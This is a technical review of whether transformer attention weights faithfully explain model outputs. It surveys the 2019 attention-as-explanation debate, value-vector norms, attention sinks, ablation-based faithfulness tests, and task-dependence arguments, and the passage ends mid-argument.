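# How well attention weights explain a transformer's output in different tasks

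## Attention weights and the tests of whether they explain an output

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, by repeatedly mixing information between its positions. Today's large language models are transformers, as are many translation and speech recognition systems. Attention weights control the mixing. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of information one position takes from another. Anyone with access to a model's internals can extract the weights and draw them as a heat map over the words, and researchers have often used these maps to explain why a model produced a particular output.

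That use assumes that a word given a high weight mattered to the output. Researchers have debated this assumption since 2019, and one suggestion is that whether it holds depends on the task. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes work in which the weights failed to explain models that classify a single text but tracked the importance of words in translation and in tasks that compare one text with another.

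### From query to output

Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the architecture. In their design the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of that position's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because the scores would otherwise grow with the size of the vectors and hamper training. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

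$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

These $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. The output for position $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

A transformer computes the attention weight on a position from queries and keys, without using the value vector that the position passes on.

A transformer layer runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and so its own attention weights. After attention, every position goes through a small feed-forward network, and the model adds the result of each step to the existing vector. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention block. BERT-base, a text-encoding model that many of the older studies examine, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 sets of weights for every position in the text. To report a single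 attention weight for a word, a researcher must therefore choose a layer, a head and a position to read from, or take an average.

Which attention weights to examine depends on the model. Many of the classifiers in the 2019 experiments had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text word by word. In that layer, a learned vector replaces the query, and the layer produces one set of weights over the words just before the model classifies the text. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested models like this in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, some with a further attention layer over whole sentences. A classifier built on BERT usually bases its output on the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text, so the obvious weights to examine are those in the marker's row in the last layer.

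In an encoder-decoder translator, the encoder processes the source sentence with self-attention, which is attention among positions of the same sequence. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using self-attention over the tokens generated so far and cross-attention to the encoded source. The cross-attention weights are the ones to examine when explaining an output, and the decoder computes a new set for each output token.

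A decoder-only language model, the design behind most chatbots, has no separate source. The prompt and answer form one sequence, and a mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the weights to examine are those from that position to the prompt, again once for each generated token.

### A large weight on a short vector

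Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector gives contributions of 0.07, 0.4 and 0.1, so the token with the largest weight contributes the least. A heat map of the weights would shade the first token darkest, but if all three vectors pointed the same way, that token would contribute about 12% of the sum and the second token about 70%.

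Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this in BERT. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, they ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplies, measured after the head's output matrix, which also stretches or shrinks the vector. Separator markers, commas and full stops had remarkably large weights but contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors and the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically stayed within about 22% of a head's average. A heat map of the weights therefore gives a rough idea of the contributions among ordinary words, but it can be badly wrong for punctuation and markers. Similar near-zero value vectors also occur in translation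 models.

Long inputs create another problem. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that once a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. With more vectors than dimensions, some vectors are combinations of others, so shifts of weight among them can cancel out. They propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, which leaves what they call effective attention. When they did this in BERT, the peak of attention on separators in the middle layers disappeared.

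### Context mixing

Besides the problems within a single head, another difficulty builds up across layers. Above the first layer, a weight on position 5 applies to a representation that combines the fifth word with information from other positions. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls this spread of information between positions "context mixing".

Brunner and colleagues measured how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position in BERT. They used gradients, which show how strongly a small change in an input token changes a vector deeper in the network. The median contribution fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% by the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

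The same study also has evidence in favour of heat maps. A simple learned projection could recover the original token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time. The original token was also usually the largest single contributor to the vector, although in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions. Most of the information from other tokens came from close neighbours. A late-layer weight in BERT therefore points to roughly the right area of the text more reliably than it points to the right word. This imprecision matters less for an explanation that picks out a passage than for one that picks out a single adjective.

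### Attention sinks

Large language models give much of their attention to a token that has nothing to do with the question. This token, called an attention sink, is usually the first one and passes on little information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large open model, went to the marker that opens the text.

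The usual explanation for attention sinks starts from softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant to the head, its attention has to go somewhere. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and the information it contributes, since a token can also get a high weight because it contributes useful information. Barbero and colleagues describe an example in Gemma 7B. One first-layer head attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise puts its weight on the opening marker. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes almost nothing by default and a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe. In this head, a weight on any token other than the sink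 is therefore quite informative.

Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks are useful because they keep a deep network from blending all its positions together. When they replaced one word of a prompt with a near-synonym, the effect spread much further through Gemma's internal vectors if they had removed the opening marker.

It is still unclear how little the sink contributes to a head's output. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured five open models and found that the sink's value vector is three to ten times shorter than a typical one in the same head. If the sink has a weight of 0.8 and its vector is a tenth of the usual length, it contributes 0.08, against at most 0.2 for all other tokens combined. At a third of the usual length, it contributes about 0.27, which is more than all the others. The vector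 also tends to point slightly against the others, so it is not just noise around zero. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes what the model generates. Removing the sink from a heat map therefore makes the map easier to read but may hide part of the computation.

Attention sinks also depend on the architecture. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that can scale a head's output towards zero, so the head can contribute almost nothing without relying on a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Two models doing the same task can therefore produce very different heat maps for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes it harder to compare tasks across models.

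### Faithfulness and plausibility

The claim that attention "explains" an output can mean two things. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A heat map that highlights "dreadful" in a negative film review is plausible, but the map alone cannot establish whether the model relied on that word.

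Words that receive little attention can still strongly affect a model's prediction. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data, so that the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns, and added a training penalty for placing attention on those words. The models still used the pronouns, but the attention heat maps no longer showed them, and people who looked at the maps wrongly took the models to be unbiased.

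Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps both terms and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a person reach a goal. Utility does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions without learning anything about how the model works.

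Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task. They illustrate this with a method that fails on some question-answering task but works on film-review sentiment. Bibal and colleagues report the reverse pattern for attention.

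### Four kinds of test

Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so every test of attention is indirect. The published tests fall into four types that measure different things.

The simplest test compares attention weights with another measure of how much the output changes when part of the input changes. That measure may be a gradient, or it may come from ablation, which involves removing a word, running the model again and recording the difference. If the two rankings of input importance agree, attention can serve as a faster substitute for the other measure. If they disagree, it is hard to know which is wrong. Bibal and colleagues cite a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which several established importance methods, including attention, agreed only slightly with one another. On that evidence, a low correlation is weak grounds for concluding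 that attention is worse than the other methods.

Ablation can produce unnatural inputs. A film review with its six strongest words removed is not a text anyone would write, and the training data may contain nothing like it. The model's output may therefore change because the input is strange, regardless of how important the missing words are. Removing a word also changes the queries and keys that later layers compute, which changes the attention pattern under study. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* avoids this second problem with value zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero within a layer but leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same.

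Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that the details of an ablation test can change which methods look faithful. They examined a gentler form of ablation that blanks out token vectors at random, with probabilities set by the importance scores. A method that assigns higher scores keeps more of the text, so it looks better when the test measures how well the kept words preserve the output. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for gradient methods, and did better on the test than every standard gradient method.

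Huang and Chan then made all methods keep the same amount of text and tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five datasets covering classification and free generation. Whether raw attention from the last layer looked informative depended on which half of the test was reported. It now beat random scores when the test kept the high-scoring words (0.49 against 0.43 on one model, 0.46 against 0.37 on the other), but was about level with them when the test removed those words (0.77 against 0.78, and 0.51 against 0.50).

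Another test replaces the weights. The experimenter keeps the trained model, makes its attention uniform, shuffled or deliberately misdirected, and checks whether the output changes. If it does not, the original weights were not needed for that output. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, because otherwise the text's vector would shrink in a way that never occurs in training. The main objection, central to the 2019 dispute over classifiers, is that replacing weights without retraining creates a model that training would not have produced. The proof by Brunner and colleagues also shows that, on long inputs, some replacements are mathematically guaranteed to leave the output unchanged, so finding one proves little about how the model uses attention in general.

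Masking whole heads is a coarser test. The loss in performance when a head is removed shows whether the task depends on that head, but not whether the words with the highest weights in it mattered. The method is still useful for choosing which heads to examine. Brunner and colleagues cite two studies that found only a small number of heads with a relevant effect on the output, which means that averaging over all heads obscures the few useful attention maps. A large effect also needs careful interpretation, because it may come from a head that the model depends on for everything. When Mudarisov and colleagues compared ways of pruning heads, a single critical head in the first layer of Gemma 7B accounted for their most extreme result.

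The remaining tests compare attention weights with human judgement. People rate heat maps of the weights or mark the words they consider important. For translation, people can compare the weights with reference alignments, which match source words to the corresponding words in the translation. The alignment error rate measures how much the links derived from attention differ from these alignments. Jacovi and Goldberg would count all of these comparisons as evidence of plausibility only, since they depend on what a person thinks the model should have used.

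We can be more confident about which words a model used when the task leaves it few options. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb "do" blanked out. Only "pictures" determines whether "do" or "does" is right, and BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before any extra training on the task, so it must have been using that word somehow. Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying it. Accounting for the length of the value vectors improved the result considerably. A reference alignment is weaker evidence of which words a translation model used, because the model can produce the right English word with help from source words that no annotator would link to it.

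## Tests on models that assign a single label

Much of the evidence against attention weights as explanations comes from models that classify a single text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the debate by proposing that if the weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of input importance, and different weights should produce a different output.

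Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. In seven of their datasets, the model assigns each text one of two labels. They also used four question-answering datasets, in which the question supplies the attention query, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

### Agreement with other measures

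Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the other on leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average τ for each dataset, with a range where the average differs between labels or subtasks. The last column is for a much simpler model, described below.

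| Dataset | BiLSTM weights and gradients | BiLSTM weights and leave-one-out | Simple model's weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
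| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (three sets of simple questions) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.4 means that about 70% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. So the BiLSTM's weights were loosely related to the other measures on most of the classification datasets, and almost unrelated to them on 20 Newsgroups.

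The question-answering rows have lower correlations than nearly all the classification rows, and SNLI has about the same correlation as the film reviews. These results don't fit a simple contrast in which attention explains a model better whenever the model reads a text in light of a question.

The low figures for question answering may be partly due to the measure. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, even when neither word matters, and a simple question may depend on only one or two words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words could add noise and that agreement might be strong for the top few words. But they argue that the same noise should affect the comparison of gradients with leave-one-out, and those two measures still agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average, with an exception for leave-one-out on SNLI. They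 also say that neither measure is a ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

The last column of the table shows results for the simple model, in which the vector for each word depends on that word alone and the attention layer averages these vectors. Its attention weights agreed with gradients much better than the BiLSTM's did on every dataset. It classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM but was markedly worse at answering questions. Since the task was the same for both models, a large part of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients came from the network underneath the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause was context mixing in the BiLSTM.

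### Different weights, same label

To test whether other weights would change the output, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its word vectors but shuffled the attention weights among the words, 100 times per text. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM put a high weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed this score by a median of only 0.006.

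They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. In simplified form, for original weights $\alpha$ and output $\hat{y}$, the search was:

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the output probabilities. The limit on this change, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the score stayed at 0.01.

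This can happen if the network has made the word vectors similar. If every vector $h_t$ is close to the same vector $h$, then $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ is close to $h$ whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1. Mohankumar and colleagues later found that similar vectors limit what attention weights can explain in recurrent models, as cited in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022).

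Changing the weights did change the prediction for patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words in the record are strong evidence of diabetes. Shuffling the weights also tended to change the answers to the CNN questions, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) pointed out in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Attention on CNN looks worse than on film reviews by rank correlation but better by shuffling, so a comparison of tasks can depend on the test.

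### Removing weights until the label changes

Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test in the same year. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how well each vector still represents its own word. Their classifiers chose among five or ten labels on four datasets of reviews and topic questions.

Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item, and where it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. But the effects were often tiny. In the recurrent models that weigh whole sentences in their final layer, neither removal changed the label in 84% to 90% of test cases, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. This is partly because texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may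 mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to label it.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the label changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one, a ranking by gradient (how strongly the probability of the predicted label responds to a small change in each weight), and a ranking by the product of weight and gradient. The attention ranking often required fewer removals than the random one. However, in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder beneath the attention layer, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

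This shows that a better ranking than attention exists, but not that attention is uninformative. The gradient ranking also has an advantage because it is computed for the same label that the test is meant to change. Finding the true minimum set was infeasible because it would require trying every subset of the input.

The number of removals needed to change a label is harder to dismiss. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median text kept its label until almost everything had been removed. Serrano and Smith then varied the encoder. Labels changed after far fewer removals when each word's vector could draw on only two neighbours on either side, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention generally worked at least as well as ranking by gradients. Jain and Wallace's results with a simple model also suggest that attention weights are a fair guide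 to the importance of words in a classifier that hasn't already mixed the words together.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing, but objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights without retraining the model. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce all of them. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which the classifier reduces to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

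Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed first checking whether a task needs attention. They retrained the classifiers with equal weight on every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, probably because the classifier barely needed attention for that task.

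They next trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on the SST sentences. They varied widely for Diabetes records without the diagnosis, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

For a fairer version of the adversarial test, they trained a whole new model $a$ to imitate the outputs of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away:

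$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL also measures the difference between two sets of attention weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes them further apart. This adversary must use one set of parameters for the whole dataset. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter still found models that were as accurate as the originals but had attention weights that differed from theirs by an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51. Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how freely the weights can change, but their basic claim held after retraining.

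The main evidence in favour of attention in Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply comes from a diagnostic test. They took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simpler classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help this classifier. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
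|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself on all four datasets, though the gain on SST was very small. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on Anemia, where those weights had stayed closer to the original ones. So the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

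The diagnostic can't settle whether the BiLSTM itself relied on those words. The IMDB adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's, yet its attention weights made the simpler model perform worse. Evidently a recurrent network can classify reviews well while attending to words that are poor evidence on their own, presumably because the information it needs has already spread to them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results are a reason for caution about seeking one true, faithful explanation in attention weights, but that attention may still offer a plausible one.

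Later work has not settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments rather than theory. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and compute an "efficient attention" that isolates the part of the weights that affects the output. They claim it plays a causal role in tasks that need contextual information, which leaves the question open for classifiers that can do without attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) repeats the objection to changing weights without retraining, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes it as established that a model's output doesn't uniquely identify its attention weights. These last two positions are compatible, and Wiegreffe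 and Pinter's adversarial models support both.

Other researchers tried to make attention a more faithful explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists their methods: sparse weights, training with guidance about where to attend, and extra training objectives for individual words. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already score the input directly.

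### An attention layer on top of BERT

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) put the same kind of attention layer on top of five encoders, including the transformer BERT, and removed words from the input text in order of importance. Their results apply to this added layer, not to the attention heads inside BERT.

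Attention weights explained BERT's labels least well. Removing the word with the highest weight changed the label in 4.8% of texts, compared with 6.2% for the two recurrent encoders and 8.0% and 9.3% for the two encoders that mix words least. With the attention ranking, changing BERT's label required removing an average of 59% of the words. With a leave-one-out ranking, it required removing only about 44%, based on the average of the published figures. The attention ranking therefore missed words that mattered, and the 59% can't be explained only by BERT's labels being harder to change.

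Their remedy, task-scaling, adds a learned score for each word in the vocabulary. If $h_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its attention weight, the vector for the whole text becomes

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s_{x_i} \, h_i$$

where $s_{x_i}$ depends on the word $x_i$ and the task but not on the surrounding text. In the simplest version, the model multiplies the word's initial vector by a learned number and adds up the entries. The score gives the model a way to mark "dreadful" as important wherever it occurs.

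With this version, the share of words that had to be removed fell from 59% to 46% for BERT when words were ranked by raw weight. The share rose slightly for the two encoders that mix words least, and removing only the top word now changed fewer labels for every encoder except BERT. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient brought much larger gains, with the share falling from 52% to 29% for BERT and from 43% to 16% for one of the recurrent encoders. This makes sense because the attention weight in a scaled model is only one of two factors that multiply the vector, and a heat map of the weights omits the other.

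Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best method needed fewer removals than leave-one-out and two gradient methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied the other three methods to models without the scaling, and scaling mostly improved those methods' results too. Part of the gain therefore comes from building a model that is easier to explain.

### Words that count against the label

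A softmax attention weight can't be negative, so a heat map of the weights may highlight evidence for and against a label in the same colour. In a restaurant review classified as negative, for example, it may highlight both "horrible garbage" and "good service".

Liu and colleagues built a test around this problem. They take the input $x^*$ with the largest weight, remove it from the input $x$, and compute the change in the model's confidence in its original label $\hat{y}$:

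$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, confidence rose when the supposedly most important input was removed, and the test counts a violation. To reduce the effect of unnatural inputs, the test averages over three removal methods.

In recurrent and convolutional classifiers, raw attention produced violations in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 28% on AG News. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cut these rates to 2% and 3%. The gradient's sign and size both help. Using only the sign gave 16% and 18%, and using only the size gave 15% and 7%.

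Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images, where the model picks an answer from a fixed list. Raw attention from the last layer had a violation rate of 45%, barely better than the 47% for random scores, so it was little help in telling which way the most important input pushed the prediction. By other measures it was clearly better than random. Removing the highly weighted inputs lowered the model's confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for randomly chosen ones, so the highly weighted inputs did matter. The best method, which combines weights and gradients across all layers, still had violations in 21% of cases. In a separate experiment on Yelp and SST, adding layers to the simpler classifiers increased violations for almost every method.

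Attention weights don't justify the usual reading of a heat map, in which the dark words are the reasons for the label. One could fairly defend the weights by saying they were never meant to show whether a word counts for or against the label, but the usual reading assumes that they do.

### Prompted and fine-tuned transformers

In recent tests on transformers, raw attention usually beats chance but is unreliable, and the result depends heavily on the model and the details of the test. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) examined seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of a text's tokens with the most attention, ran the model on those, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They then did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attention set beats, so 50% is chance, and they call anything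 above 60% faithful.

When the other tokens were deleted, attention passed the 60% mark in 9 of the 21 combinations of model and single-text dataset, and fell below 50% in four. The spread was widest on IMDB, from 44% for GPT-2 to 95% for Qwen 2.5. On e-SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, attention passed the 60% mark for all seven models.

That apparent advantage for sentence pairs does not always hold when the test method changes. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, replacing the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. On e-SNLI, the win rate dropped from 86% to 43% for Llama 3.2 but stayed at about 77% for Qwen 2.5. On IMDB, attention usually scored higher with replacement than with deletion, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves a very strange text. Changing the method moved five of the 28 combinations across a 55% threshold.

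The win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-2 on short film-review sentences, it ranged from 43% to 73% across five prompts. The prompt with the highest win rate had an accuracy of only 52% on a task with two labels, so the 73% measures how well attention explained a classifier that was close to guessing. Win rates under deletion also varied with the language of the text, from 16% for GPT-2 in French to 83% for Qwen 2.5 in German.

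Gradients did worse than attention in these models, which reverses the 2019 ranking. On the short film-review sentences, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models in the deletion test. Of the 18 below-chance results in that test, 14 came from gradients, which often picked out function words at the start of a sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, which may hide the few useful ones. They also tested a BERT classifier with a stricter measure, counting how often an explanation beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin. Attention did so for 33% of IMDB reviews, and gradients did so for 57%. Attention did so for none of the short sentences, and the best method for only 11% of them.

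Some evidence suggests that BERT's separate heads contain information that averaging loses. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) used an F1 score to measure the overlap between explanations of fine-tuned BERT classifiers and the words that people had marked as important. Averaged attention from the last layer scored 0.327 on film-review sentences and 0.362 on hate speech, above the random scores of 0.258 and 0.293. On judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored 0.353, below the random 0.387. Attention rollout, a standard method that multiplies the weights through all the layers, scored 0.133 on the film reviews, well below random.

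Mihaila then trained a small network on the last layer's weights, keeping the 12 heads separate and using the attention from the classification marker to each word and from each word back to the marker. The network learned from two tasks at a time and was tested on the third. It scored 0.398, 0.473 and 0.468, the best of all the methods on each task. But this is evidence of plausibility, since the network learned to predict what people would mark rather than what BERT used. The two can be almost unrelated, as Basu and Chakraborty found when they compared their win rates with human markings on e-SNLI and the correlation was below 0.04 in each of the three models they checked.

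## The same tests run on several kinds of task

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that results from single-text classifiers would not hold for other tasks, and ran similar tests on three kinds of task. The single-text tasks used reviews and news stories. The paired-text tasks were question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the sequence generation task was translation between English and German. They concluded that attention weights explain the output in paired-text and generation tasks, but not in single-text classification. The idea that the answer depends on the task largely comes from this paper, and Bibal and colleagues mention two earlier surveys that cite it on this point.

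Vashishth and colleagues also wanted to reconcile the 2019 results with studies that had found grammatical patterns in attention. These findings conflicted less than they seemed to, because a grammatical pattern describes what a head does in general. Clark and colleagues, for example, had found heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects, but a model can have such heads even if its weights are a poor guide to why a particular review got its label.

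### Attention as a gate

Their explanation for the difference between tasks starts from the formula for the weights. In the single-text models, a recurrent network produces a vector $h_i$ for each word, and the attention layer computes

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top c)}$$

The model learns $W$, $b$ and $c$ in training and uses the same values for every text, so the attention weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the text. The classifier receives the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$.

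Vashishth and colleagues compare this with a gating unit, a component that scales a signal by an amount computed from the same signal:

$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate's weights become the attention weights if $f$ leaves the input unchanged, $g(X)$ is $c^\top \tanh(WX + b)$, and a softmax replaces the sigmoid. The paper infers that the weights in a single-text model are not really attention and do not show the reasoning behind a prediction.

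In a paired-text model, the weights on the first text $x$ also depend on the final vector of the second text $y$:

$$u_i = \tanh(W_1 h_i^x + W_2 h_{\text{last}}^y)$$

In translation, they depend on the decoder's current state, which changes with every output word. The comparison with a gate therefore fails for both.

The argument that attention works like a gate is weaker than it looks, because the two behave differently. A sigmoid gate treats each word separately, so it can let every word through or none. A softmax divides a fixed total among the words, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Replacing one function with the other shows only that gates and attention resemble each other.

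An attention weight that acts as a gate would still be informative, because if it shuts out a word's vector, we know the classifier made its prediction without that vector.

The two formulas also differ less than the argument requires. For any given question and passage, $W_2 h_{\text{last}}^y$ is a fixed vector that takes the place of $b$, so the paired-text model does the same arithmetic on that input as the single-text model. An explanation of one answer concerns only one input. The models differ across inputs, because the paired-text model can give the same passage different weights when the question changes.

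Jain and Wallace's results also count against the gating explanation. Attention agreed much better with gradients in their simple model than in their BiLSTM, although both received the same single texts as input. If the form of the attention layer caused the low agreement, agreement should have been low in the simple model too.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) offer another explanation, that training includes no objective for individual words. A classifier is trained only to predict the final label, so nothing keeps the vector at position 5 close to the fifth word. When they added terms that tie each vector to its own word, changes to the attention weights affected the output more and explanations based on the weights became more faithful, without harming classification. They warn that the method is not foolproof. In their account, the problem lies in the vectors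 beneath the attention layer, which training can change without adding a second text.

### When the weights decide the answer

Shuffling the weights can matter in one task and not in another. Suppose, for example, that a sentiment classifier combines two word vectors, which its final layer scores at +1.0 and +0.8 for "positive". The total is 0.98 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.82 with the weights swapped. No choice of weights can bring the total below 0.8, so the label is always "positive".

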